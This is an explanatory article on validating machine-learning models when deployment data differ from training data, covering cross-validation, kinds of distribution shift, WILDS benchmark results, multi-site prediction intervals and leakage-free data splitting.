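# Validating machine-learning models under conditions that differ from training

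## Training, validation and deployment data

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function reproduces the known answers, or labels, in a collection of examples. Performance on these examples is a poor guide to later performance, because a program that merely stored each one with its label would make no mistakes on them but could not label a new example. Developers therefore validate a model by scoring it on labelled examples kept out of training, which lets them estimate how well it will work once people use it.

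Held-out examples usually come from the same hospitals, cameras or years as the training examples. The deployment setting, meaning the place, time, users and workflow where the model will be used, may be quite different. The data distribution in that setting is the target distribution, and any difference between it and the training distribution is a distribution shift. Most validation theory assumes there is no shift.

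### Choosing a model and estimating its performance

Developers commonly divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to compare candidate models, including versions of one model with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They use the test set only after making every choice, to get a final estimate of performance. The EU's AI Act makes roughly the same distinctions. *Article 3*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its "non-learnable parameters", and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Some writers swap the terms "validation" and "test", so it is safer to check how a team used a dataset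 than to rely on its name.

Langaas (2023), in *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, separates model selection, which means finding the best of several models for a task, from model assessment, which means evaluating the one selected. Using the same data for both distorts the assessment somewhat. Suppose that two models each have a true error rate of 20%, and that a small validation set shows either 18% or 22% for each of them, independently and with equal chance. The developer picks the model with the lower figure. That figure is 22% only when both models show 22%, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 18%, so the selected model's measured error averages 19%, one percentage point below its true error, although neither model's estimate was biased on its own. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech contain a two-model example with the same 75% chance of underestimating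 the selected model's error. The slides classify data as a validation set once an estimate based on them affects which model a developer picks, even if the data were originally meant for another use.

This gets worse with more candidates or noisier scores. With ten such models, the winner scores 18% in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. With two models that could each score 15% or 25% instead, the average winning score would be 17.5%. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) argues that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias, because a search over many settings can fit the noise in the criterion just as training can fit the noise in the examples.

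### Cross-validation

When a dataset is small, holding out examples for scoring leaves fewer to train on, and a score based on only a few examples is very noisy. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and scoring, but never scores a model on examples it was trained on. In K-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles n examples and splits them into K equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one fold, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats until each fold has been held out once. The estimated error is the average (1/n) Σ eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error on example i from the model that was not trained on it. With 100 examples and ten folds, the developer trains ten models on 90 examples each. If the models make 13 mistakes in total on the held-out examples, the estimated error rate is 13%.

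A simpler scheme draws a fresh random split each time, but it wastes some of the data. With five random splits that each hold out a fifth of the examples, about a third of the examples (0.8⁵) are never scored, while others are scored several times. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) explains the effect on variance by giving each example one weight for its part in scoring and another for its part in training. K-fold fixes both weights at 1/n for every example, whereas under repeated random splitting they vary from draw to draw and add noise unrelated to the data. To a first approximation, K-fold therefore has the smallest possible variance, regardless of the number of folds.

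After cross-validation, a developer usually trains a final model on all the data and releases it, so users get none of the ten models that produced the cross-validation score. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size from the same source. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the fitted model's own error. In this setting, once the inputs are fixed, the score is statistically independent of the fitted model's error, so it gives no information about whether that model has a lower error than most.

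The usual margin of error for cross-validation is also too narrow, because each example is used to train some models and test another, which makes the errors correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 input features, Bates and colleagues computed intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. This is a hard case because there are far more features than examples, but that is common in small medical datasets.

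### The same-distribution premise

These results all assume that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution and that future cases will come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the average error on examples that had no influence on the model is an unbiased estimate of its future error, and the estimate becomes more precise as the number of examples grows. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 such examples right, its estimated accuracy has a standard error of just under one percentage point. If future cases come from a different distribution, the calculation gives the same standard error, but the model's accuracy on those cases may be far from 90%.

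*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case that some of its writers saw first-hand. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet.

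In a hypothetical study of 500 patients and 500 students, a model that in effect learned to call every older man ill would be right on every held-out sample, however the developer shuffled the folds. If a clinic then used it on 1,000 older men, of whom 100 had the disease, the model would call all of them ill and be right about only 100, an accuracy of 10%. Ten times as many patients and students would only have made the start-up more confident in the wrong accuracy estimate.

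### Covariate, label and concept shift

Nobody can guard against every possible difference between training and use. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A two-way classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 5%, and inspecting the pictures would not reveal the change. Any claim about performance under shift therefore needs an assumption about what stays fixed, and each standard kind of shift is defined by such an assumption.

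Let x be the input, y the label, p the training distribution and q the target distribution. The joint distribution p(x, y) factors as p(x) p(y∣x) or as p(y) p(x∣y), where the bar means "given". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) classifies the three main kinds of distribution shift by which factor changes between p and q.

| Kind | From training to target | In words | Everyday example |
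|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) p(y∣x) → q(x) p(y∣x) | Different inputs turn up, but the right answer for any given input is the same | A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them |
| Label shift | p(y) p(x∣y) → q(y) p(x∣y) | Some classes become more common, but members of each class look as they did | Flu spreads in winter, with the same symptoms as before |
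| Concept shift | p(x) p(y∣x) → p(x) q(y∣x) | The right answer for the same input changes | The same fizzy drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States |

Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. The kinds of shift in the table overlap, because label shift can also change p(y∣x). Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without flu do. In summer, when 5% of patients have flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. In January, when 30% of patients have flu, that probability rises to 77%, even though flu causes fever just as often as before. A model trained on summer data will therefore greatly underestimate the probability of flu in feverish patients in January.

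Real cases also combine different kinds of shift. Dive into Deep Learning classifies the blood test as covariate shift, which fits the difference between students and clinic patients. But for a model that uses little except age, the chance of illness at a given age also changed. Every older man in the start-up's data was ill, compared with one in ten at the imagined clinic.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three to validate for in advance. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is, calls it the hardest kind for any model that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Labels collected before the shift are evidence only about the old relation. In practice the change tends to be gradual, as when new products slowly displace old ones in online advertising,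 and recent labels then remain mostly useful.

### New domains and changed proportions

A separate distinction is where the target data come from. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat all the data as a mixture of domains. The training distribution is Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is its share. The shares can change in two ways.

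In one kind of shift between training and deployment, the target domains were absent from training. This happens when a hospital buys a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from other hospitals, or when a wildlife project moves its species classifier to new camera traps. In the other kind, every target domain was present in training but the proportions differ. For that kind, Koh and colleagues usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the domain where the model does worst.

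A model that identifies land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. On a validation set of 90% American and 10% African images, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 55.3 + 0.1 × 32.8, or about 53%. A customer whose images were 80% African and 20% American should expect about 37%. If the kind of images from each region stays the same, the developer can calculate these figures in advance and promise that accuracy won't fall below 32.8% on any mixture of the two.

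Reweighting is not possible for a new hospital because its P_d is missing from the data, and the model may score lower there than at any known hospital. The best a developer can do is treat some known hospitals as if they were new and hope that the actual new hospital resembles them. Many applications combine both problems. The satellite dataset does so by design, since its test images come from later years than the training images and from regions with very unequal coverage.

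### Continuous validation and monitoring

A validation result goes out of date when the team retrains the model on new data, replaces a component, or takes on a customer in another country, because the result describes the old model or setting. From here on, continuous validation means repeating validation before release each time the model, its data or its intended setting changes. Monitoring takes place after release, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines it as collecting and analysing runtime data from a production system.

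Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating such work, includes a step that matches the narrower sense of validation. Before a retrained model replaces the current one, the developer scores it on held-out data, compares it with the current model, and checks that its performance is consistent across segments such as customer regions. The guide calls this offline validation. Online validation follows, in a limited release or a side-by-side trial on live traffic, and belongs with monitoring because it involves real users. Monitoring can in turn lead to more validation, since the guide's reasons to retrain include a fall in live performance and a marked change in incoming data, and a retrained model needs validating again.

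Industry often uses "continuous validation" for both testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Iguazio's *What is Continuous Validation?*, a software vendor's glossary entry, covers tests at deployment and later monitoring. Some researchers use the term only for work after release. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) uses it for tracking whether a deployed model still achieves its purpose, and contrasts monitoring in general with evaluation and testing at discrete points before deployment. A supplier's assurance that its model undergoes continuous validation may therefore mean that someone checks each version before customers get it, or only that someone monitors the model for failures after release.

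### Split, metric, selection rule and reuse

Two teams with the same labelled data can report very different figures for the same model, depending on how they split the data. If a team shuffles slides from five hospitals and holds out a random fifth, it measures how well the model does on more slides from those hospitals. Holding out all the slides from one hospital instead gives some indication of how the model would do at a new hospital. A careless split can also cause leakage, in which training draws on information that would be unavailable in use.

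The metric and the selection rule, the procedure that turns validation scores into a choice of model, can change which model users get. Suppose a hypothetical rival to the satellite model scores 50% on the Americas and 40% on Africa. On the mostly American validation set, the satellite model scores 53% and the rival 49%, so a team that selects on average accuracy will release the satellite model. A team that selects on worst-group accuracy will release the rival, which is more accurate for the customer with mostly African images, at 42% against 37%.

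Reuse of test data is harder to see from outside, because a published score rarely comes with a count of the attempts behind it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. This did less damage than theory would suggest, at least for choosing between models. Image classifiers that ranked high on ImageNet, the best-known shared dataset of the 2010s, generally ranked high on other image datasets too. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets, and a developer about to release a model needs to know its accuracy in the new setting. Automated pipelines encourage the same habit on a smaller scale. A team that compares every new version with the current one on a single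 "test" dataset is using that dataset to choose models, so after a few rounds it has become a validation set and the team no longer has a test set.

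## What a robustness estimate measures

Developers use "robustness" for at least four quantities: a model's performance in one named setting, its average performance over many settings, its performance in the worst setting, and the performance it loses because of a distribution shift. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In the table below, A_d(f) is the expected accuracy of model f on data from domain d. The examples come from GlobalWheat, one of the ten WILDS datasets, in which a model must find wheat heads (the grain-bearing tips of the plants) in overhead photographs. Koh and colleagues trained a model on photographs of fields in Europe and tested it on photographs from 21 sessions in North America and Australia.

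| Quantity | Formula | GlobalWheat example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a named target t | A_t(f) | 77.1% in Saskatoon, Canada |
| Average over a population μ of settings | E[A_d(f)], d ∼ μ | 49.6% over the 21 sessions |
| Worst performance in a set D of settings | min A_d(f), d ∈ D | 16.0% in one session in Maricopa, Arizona |
| Drop caused by the shift | A_t(f_t) − A_t(f) | 1.2 points in Saskatoon, 13.7 points on average |

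In the last row, f_t is the same kind of model trained on data from the target. For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues approximated f_t with a model trained partly on images from the target sessions.

The size of a drop does not determine how well a model performs under the new conditions. The shift lowered the wheat model's accuracy by about 19 points both in that Maricopa session and in one in Manhattan, Kansas, but its accuracy was 16.0% in the first and 48.7% in the second. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, express the drop as a ratio, the model's error in a new domain divided by the error of the same method fitted to that domain. They point out that a model with large errors everywhere can have a low ratio. The ratio is useful for deciding whether to collect data from the new domain, but a customer cannot use it to work out how often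 the model will be wrong.

The lowest accuracy among the observed domains can overestimate worst-case accuracy, because the worst setting may be missing from the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) also notes this bias. Without the two Maricopa sessions, for example, the worst GlobalWheat accuracy would have been 29.0%. In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024), Hwang, Kang and colleagues modified five image datasets so that they could work out a model's true performance on unseen distributions. The average over test domains approximated it poorly, and a measure they call "worst+gap" did better.

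### Keeping the evaluation data fixed

The usual way to measure a drop is to score one model on held-out data from the training source and again on the target, then subtract. Koh and colleagues argue that this mixes two effects, because the new setting may simply be harder. Writing p for the training distribution, the usual difference splits into two parts:

A_p(f) − A_t(f) = [A_p(f) − A_t(f_t)] + [A_t(f_t) − A_t(f)]

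The first bracket compares how well a model can do in each place when it is trained there, and only the second is the drop caused by the shift. For example, farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. A model trained in Europe would probably lose accuracy in such a region, but a model trained in that region might also be less accurate there than the European model is in Europe. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing two models on the same target data, one trained without data from the target and one trained with it.

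On GlobalWheat, the estimated drop depends a good deal on the comparison used. The European model scored 77.1% on held-out European images and 51.2% on the target sessions, an apparent drop of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training images with half of the target images and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3% and the European model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. So nearly half of the apparent drop may come from the target fields being harder.

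The usual comparison can also miss a loss of accuracy. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, a model trained on four product categories predicted star ratings with 75.4% accuracy in those categories and 75.2% for clothing, shoes and jewellery. A model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% in that category, so the first model's accuracy there was almost eight points lower than it could have been.

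A model can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. Koh and colleagues trained a model on New York police records to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. At a threshold where the model found 60% of the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. Training only on Black pedestrians did not improve their figure, which was 13.1%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. A training method designed to resist distribution shift would not fix that.

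A developer who has target labels but cannot train a second model can still break down the change in error. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a standard formula in which Z₀ and Z₁ are the average loss at a given input in the old and new domains:

E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first term is the effect of covariate shift, and the second the effect of concept shift. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of sharp photographs and 25% of blurred ones. If the share of blurred photographs rises from 20% to 60%, its error rate rises from 9% to 17%. If the new site also labels blurred photographs differently, so that the model gets 30% of them wrong, the error rate reaches 20%. Of the total rise of 11 percentage points, eight come from the change in inputs and three from the change in labels.

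That eight-point drop on blurred photographs could mean that they are hard for any model, or that this model saw too few of them in training. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these possibilities by dividing the change in loss into three parts: harder but familiar examples becoming more common, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. More training data from the target distribution is most likely to help with the last.

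### Five in-distribution baselines

Measuring a drop in performance requires a baseline for how well the model would do without the shift. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get one.

| Baseline | Trained on | Scored on | What can distort the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | A small target training set lowers the baseline |
| Mixed-to-test | Training source and target | Target | One model has to fit both distributions, which can lower the baseline |
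| Train-to-train | Training source | Training source | The target may be easier or harder than the source |
| Average | All groups | All groups, for comparison with the worst one | The worst group may be harder or have noisier labels |
| Random split | Shuffled mix of both | Shuffled mix of both | The mix may be easier or harder than the target |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but it is fair only with as many labelled examples from the target as from the training source. Koh and colleagues could not run it on any of the ten WILDS datasets. Where they could, they used mixed-to-test, which also checks whether one model can fit both distributions. If no model can, a better training method is unlikely to close the gap.

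A train-to-train baseline can understate the drop in performance caused by a distribution shift. This happened with a genomics dataset that was left out of WILDS, where the task was to predict where a protein called JUND binds to DNA in different types of cell. On cell types absent from training, the models had an average precision of 42.9 out of 100. That was about 11 points below the train-to-train baseline of 54.1, but nearly 20 points below the 62.4 reached by models trained and tested on a single cell type. The train-to-train baseline was low because one model could not fit several cell types at once.

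The train-to-train baseline is reasonable when there are many domains and the training domains are chosen at random. In iWildCam, a WILDS dataset of animal photographs from 323 automatic cameras, Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, so neither set should be much harder than the other. There is no similar reason to expect equal difficulty with the average baseline, which they used for the online comments in CivilComments and for Amazon reviews split by user.

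### The drops in WILDS

The headline WILDS results are for models trained in the standard way around 2020, and they come from different baselines:

| Dataset | Shift | Measure | Baseline | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | Accuracy in detecting tumour tissue | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | Macro F1, an average of per-species scores | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
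| GlobalWheat | New continents | Accuracy in finding wheat heads | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |

The Camelyon17 drop of 22.9 points is therefore not comparable with the GlobalWheat drop of 13.7. Koh and colleagues did run a mixed-to-test comparison for Camelyon17, moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides was 82.9%, against 71.0% without the extra slide. By this comparison, the shift accounts for about 12 points, which is probably an underestimate because one slide provides little training data from the hospital. Results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 6.3 points.

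WILDS includes only datasets on which a shift caused a substantial drop in performance, so it overstates the harm from an average real-world shift. Koh and colleagues also list real shifts that did little or no harm. A model that recognised which kinds of object appear in driving scenes went from 87.9% in New York to 86.9% in California. Another, trained on a mix of day and other times, did slightly better on images taken outside daytime, at 89.7% against 87.1%. Models trained on Amazon reviews from before 2014 lost at most 1.1 points on reviews from any later year, and the equivalent figure for Yelp was 3.1. The driving results may understate the harm, however, since other researchers found larger losses on the same images when a model had to draw a box around each object.

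### Predicting accuracy at a new site

A developer with no data from the target can use leave-one-domain-out validation, which is cross-validation where each fold is a whole domain. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the developer repeats every model-building step with each hospital, region or study held out in turn, and reports the spread of results as well as a summary.

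Suppose that a developer has data from five hospitals and gets leave-one-site-out accuracies of 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.79 and 0.90. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation between sites is s = 0.0545. With five sites, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.776, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The confidence interval for the mean is

0.882 ± 2.776 × s/√5, or about 0.81 to 0.95.

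This interval is for the average over all hospitals of this sort. A sixth hospital will differ from that average, so its own accuracy needs a prediction interval, which adds the variation between sites to the uncertainty about the mean:

0.882 ± 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.72 to 1.05.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the prediction interval runs from 0.72 to 1. A hospital that reads "0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.95" could easily mistake 0.81 for the lowest accuracy it should expect, although accuracy was already lower than that at one of the five hospitals. Adding more sites would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but if the standard deviation stayed the same, the prediction interval would never get narrower than about 0.78 to 0.99.

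An interval that goes past 1 also shows that the normal distribution fits these scores badly. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records*, a review of models that predict a heart-rhythm disorder, converts each score c to log(c/(1 − c)) because performance across studies is often skewed. Applying this conversion to the five accuracies gives a prediction interval of 0.65 to 0.97. The lower limit moved by seven points with no change in the data, so its second decimal place is unreliable. The review also warns that standard prediction intervals based on few studies can miss new results more often than they should, and uses Bayesian methods instead. *Community-based prediction models of cardiovascular events, acute exacerbations and all-cause mortality*, a 2026 review of models for patients with chronic lung disease, also uses Bayesian methods and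 requires at least three validation cohorts before pooling a model's results.

Performance is sometimes much steadier than in the hospital example. Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts which adults with covid-19 will deteriorate, developed on 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. The c statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. For this model, it ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the held-out regions. This is good evidence that the model would perform similarly in another UK region, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in a hospital in another country.

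### Do the sites come from one population?

The prediction interval is calculated as if all six hospitals had been picked at random from the same population. The calculation allows for differences among hospitals, but not for a systematic difference between the sixth and the first five.

The developer can check the premise by predicting each known site's accuracy from the others. In the example, the interval calculated from the other four hospitals contains the actual accuracy for every hospital except the one at 0.79, where the interval is 0.83 to 0.98. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, at least one of five sites will miss by this much about 8% of the time even when the premise is true, so the test is suggestive at best. It would be more useful to find out how that hospital differs from the others. If it uses an unusual scanner and the sixth hospital has the same one, 0.79 may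 be a better guess than 0.88.

GlobalWheat allows a harsher test. Four of its sessions took place in Manhattan, Kansas, where the European model scored between 48.7% and 53.2%. A developer who treated them as four independent sites would get a 95% prediction interval of about 42% to 59% for the next site. Of the other 17 sessions, 12 fell outside that interval, including Saskatoon at 77.1% and Maricopa at 16.0% and 17.9%. Some of these sessions had only a handful of images, but the Saskatoon session and the two Maricopa sessions had more than 50 each. The four Kansas sessions therefore count as little more than one site in a forecast about other places.

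A robustness estimate therefore depends heavily on how a domain is defined. Andrews and colleagues studied how well models predict people's choices between lotteries. They had 44 groups of experimental subjects, but 30 of the groups came from a single paper. They repeated the analysis with each paper as one domain and got similar results. Anyone whose sites fall into groups can run the same check with little extra work.

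The choice of test site can also break the premise. Koh and colleagues chose the Camelyon17 test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Their models scored 70.3% there and 84.9% at another hospital that was also absent from training, so a developer with only one outside hospital could have reported either figure. The 84.9% is slightly inflated because Koh and colleagues used that hospital to decide when to stop training. In practice, site selection often biases estimates upward, since the hospitals that share data may be the better organised ones. Andrews and colleagues cite a programme of energy-saving experiments whose early sites had characteristics linked to larger effects.

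### How many sites are enough

Andrews and colleagues give a guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Take n domains, train on r of them, record the error on each of the others, and pool the errors over every possible choice. If the domains are independent draws from one population, the error in a new domain will be at or below the τ quantile of the pooled errors with probability at least

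τ(n − r)/(n + 1).

A 90% guarantee requires 19 domains and a 95% guarantee requires 39 when each model is trained on one domain and the limit is the largest pooled error. With five hospitals, four of them used for training each time, the formula guarantees only a one-in-six chance that the limit holds. The real probability may be far higher, but five sites are too few to establish this without further assumptions such as normality.

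Andrews and colleagues used data from 44 groups of people to compare cumulative prospect theory, a standard economic model of choice under risk, with a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. The random forest predicted slightly better in most groups when trained and tested on the same group. In a new group, the 81% interval for the economic model's error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 times the best achievable error, while the random forest's ran from 1.02 to 6.42. The intervals were almost identical among groups that had seen the same lotteries, so the random forest's wider interval seems to have come from unfamiliar inputs.

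The guarantee weakens if the new domain comes from a different population from the observed ones. Suppose any kind of domain could be anywhere from half to twice as common among future domains as among the observed ones. Even after widening the interval to allow for this, the guarantee for 44 domains falls from 81% to 70%. A developer has to choose the factor of two by judgement, because the observed domains contain no information about it.

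Adding patients from the same hospitals makes each hospital's score more precise and may improve the model, but only adding hospitals provides new information about how hospitals differ. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee for unseen domains that requires both a minimum number of training domains and a minimum number of examples in each. The minimum number of examples per domain increases with the number of domains, because the estimates for all of them must be accurate at once.

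Few teams can collect data from 39 hospitals by themselves. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a 2024 paper on brain haemorrhage, recommends leave-one-site-out validation over a test at one outside site, but notes that the data usually come from large international collaborations and that the people who built the model normally run the validation, so the result is not independent. Routine health records can sometimes supply enough sites. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a heart-failure prediction study that used the records of 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England, enough to observe the spread between practices directly.

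## How the validation data are split

Shuffling all the slides and holding out a whole hospital are two ways to split a dataset. The table lists five types of split, the deployment question each one answers, and a common way each one fails.

| Split | What the developer holds out | Deployment question | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual examples | How well will the model do on more cases from the same sources? | Near-copies of held-out examples stay in the training set |
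| By source | Every example from some patients, cameras or hospitals | How well will it do at a new source? | The score depends on which few sources the developer held out |
| By time | Everything after a date | How well will it do once its training data are out of date? | The held-out period is unlike the future |
| By place | Blocks of a map | How well will it do where nobody has taken measurements? | The blocks are much further from the training data than the places that matter |
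| By structure | Groups of similar molecules | How well will it do on a new kind of molecule? | Molecules in different groups can still be very similar |

### Random splits and near-duplicates

A random split suits a model that will see more cases from its training sources, provided that the examples are independent of each other. A random split is misleading when examples come in groups. Wildlife cameras, for example, often take a burst of photographs about a second apart when something moves. Suppose that every burst has three photographs and the developer puts a random 80% of all photographs in the training set. The chance that the other two photographs in a held-out photograph's burst were also held out is 4% (0.2²). The other 96% of held-out photographs have at least one near-copy in the training set, labelled with the right answer. This is leakage, because a camera in use takes new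 bursts that contain no labelled photographs.

Medical images have the same problem. The public ChestX-ray14 collection has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of about 3.6 per patient. If a developer splits the images at random, many patients will have images in both the training and validation sets, and a model can gain accuracy by recognising a patient's anatomy instead of the disease. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this.

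A random split sometimes tests a model in a situation that would not arise in practice. For the Camelyon17 tumour data, Koh and colleagues cut 50 tissue slides into about 450,000 small patches. They provided no in-distribution test set, because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches. The in-distribution accuracy of 93.2% was measured on validation patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so it is not an estimate of accuracy on new slides, even from the same hospitals.

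Teams can also cause leakage by processing the data before they split it. If they duplicate scans of a rare disease to balance the classes before shuffling and splitting the data, copies of the same scan can end up in both the training and validation sets. If they rescale each measurement by its average over the whole dataset, the held-out values influence the training inputs. Teams can avoid both problems by splitting the data first.

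### The two versions of iWildCam

Version 1.0 of iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs, split the photographs from its training cameras at random between the training set and the in-distribution test set, so photographs from one burst could end up in both. Version 2.0 split them by date, which kept each burst together. In both versions, the out-of-distribution test set came from cameras not used in training.

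For version 2.0, Koh and colleagues divided the dates at random among the training, validation and test sets. When a camera had too few dates to appear in all three, they put its photographs in the training set, because the in-distribution test is meant to cover only cameras that the model has seen.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared dozens of models' scores on familiar and new cameras. On version 2.0, models first trained on ImageNet that scored higher on familiar cameras generally scored higher on new ones too. A straight line accounted for 88% of the variation (R² = 0.881) after a rescaling that stretches scores near 0 and 1, compared with 54% for models trained from scratch. On version 1.0 the relationship was much weaker. Almost all the models first trained on ImageNet scored highly on familiar cameras, but their scores on new cameras varied widely,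 so a developer comparing their scores on familiar cameras would have learned very little about which would work best at a new site.

Miller and colleagues suggest that near-identical photographs in the training and test sets could explain the vertical line. But besides the split, their two experiments also differed in image size and, slightly, in learning rates and training lengths, and the version 1.0 runs did not filter out doubtful labels. Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. That is plausible, since the other changes seem too small to produce such a pattern, but the comparison does not prove it.

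Version 2.0 still has some leakage. A camera that takes an empty picture of the same clearing at noon on two different days produces near-duplicates, and a split by date can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The test dates are also scattered among the training dates, so the score estimates performance on other days within the period covered by the training data. It may overestimate performance in the following year.

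### Splits by source

To split by source, the developer puts all the examples from any one source in the same set, either training or validation. Sources are often nested, as when patches come from slides, slides from patients, and patients from hospitals. Holding out whole patients tests the model on new patients at known hospitals, but not at new hospitals. The developer should therefore split at the highest level that will be new in deployment.

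Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured both kinds of performance with one dataset. They took 57,868 photographs from 20 wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and set aside nine cameras for testing and one for validation. For the other ten, they trained on photographs from even-numbered days and tested on those from odd-numbered days. They also took a small validation set from the even-numbered days, keeping each burst of photographs entirely in either training or validation. The table gives the share of animals that the model misclassified, excluding empty photographs.

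| Input | Familiar cameras, other days | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the error in both settings, but the model still made more than twice as many errors at new cameras. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. More photographs from the same cameras would not have closed the gap either. In another experiment with cropped animals, using all the available training photographs instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

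Beery and colleagues alternated days because a single cut-off date introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife, which would have made the cameras harder to compare. This was a sensible choice for isolating the effect of location. But a park that keeps its cameras in place will also face new seasons, so it should probably expect an error rate above 19%.

The score also depends on which sources the developer holds out, as with the two outside hospitals in Camelyon17. The difference was also large in RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of microscope images of cells from 51 experimental batches. The task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. A model trained on 33 batches was right 19.4% of the time on four held-out batches and 29.9% of the time on another 14. Batches can differ in cell type, and the model does worse on some types than others, which could explain part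 of the gap.

### Splits by time

A model that will be used next year should be tested on data from after its training period. For the WILDS satellite images, Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013, used 2013 to 2015 for validation, and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, and it rose to 48.6% when they replaced some of the training images with later ones. The test images are at least three years newer than the original training images, so the lower figure is relevant to a team that rarely retrains. A team that retrains every few months would probably do better.

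Splitting by date is not enough when a label depends on later events. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and it trains on discharges up to 31 March and validates on those in April. The label for a patient discharged on 20 March depends on what happens up to 19 April, so the hospital would not have known it on 31 March. It should therefore drop discharges after 1 March from the training set, because their 30 days had not passed by 31 March.

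This step is called purging. Marcos López de Prado developed purged cross-validation in 2017 for financial data whose labels overlap in time. The method holds out each period in turn and trains on data from before and after that period, so it needs a gap on each side. In the hospital example, the labels for April depend on readmissions up to 30 May, so the hospital would also drop discharges from 1 to 30 May. It might then leave out a further stretch, called an embargo, in case events in April had lingering effects. For a dataset of 1,000 observations, a 5% embargo removes the 50 observations after each held-out period.

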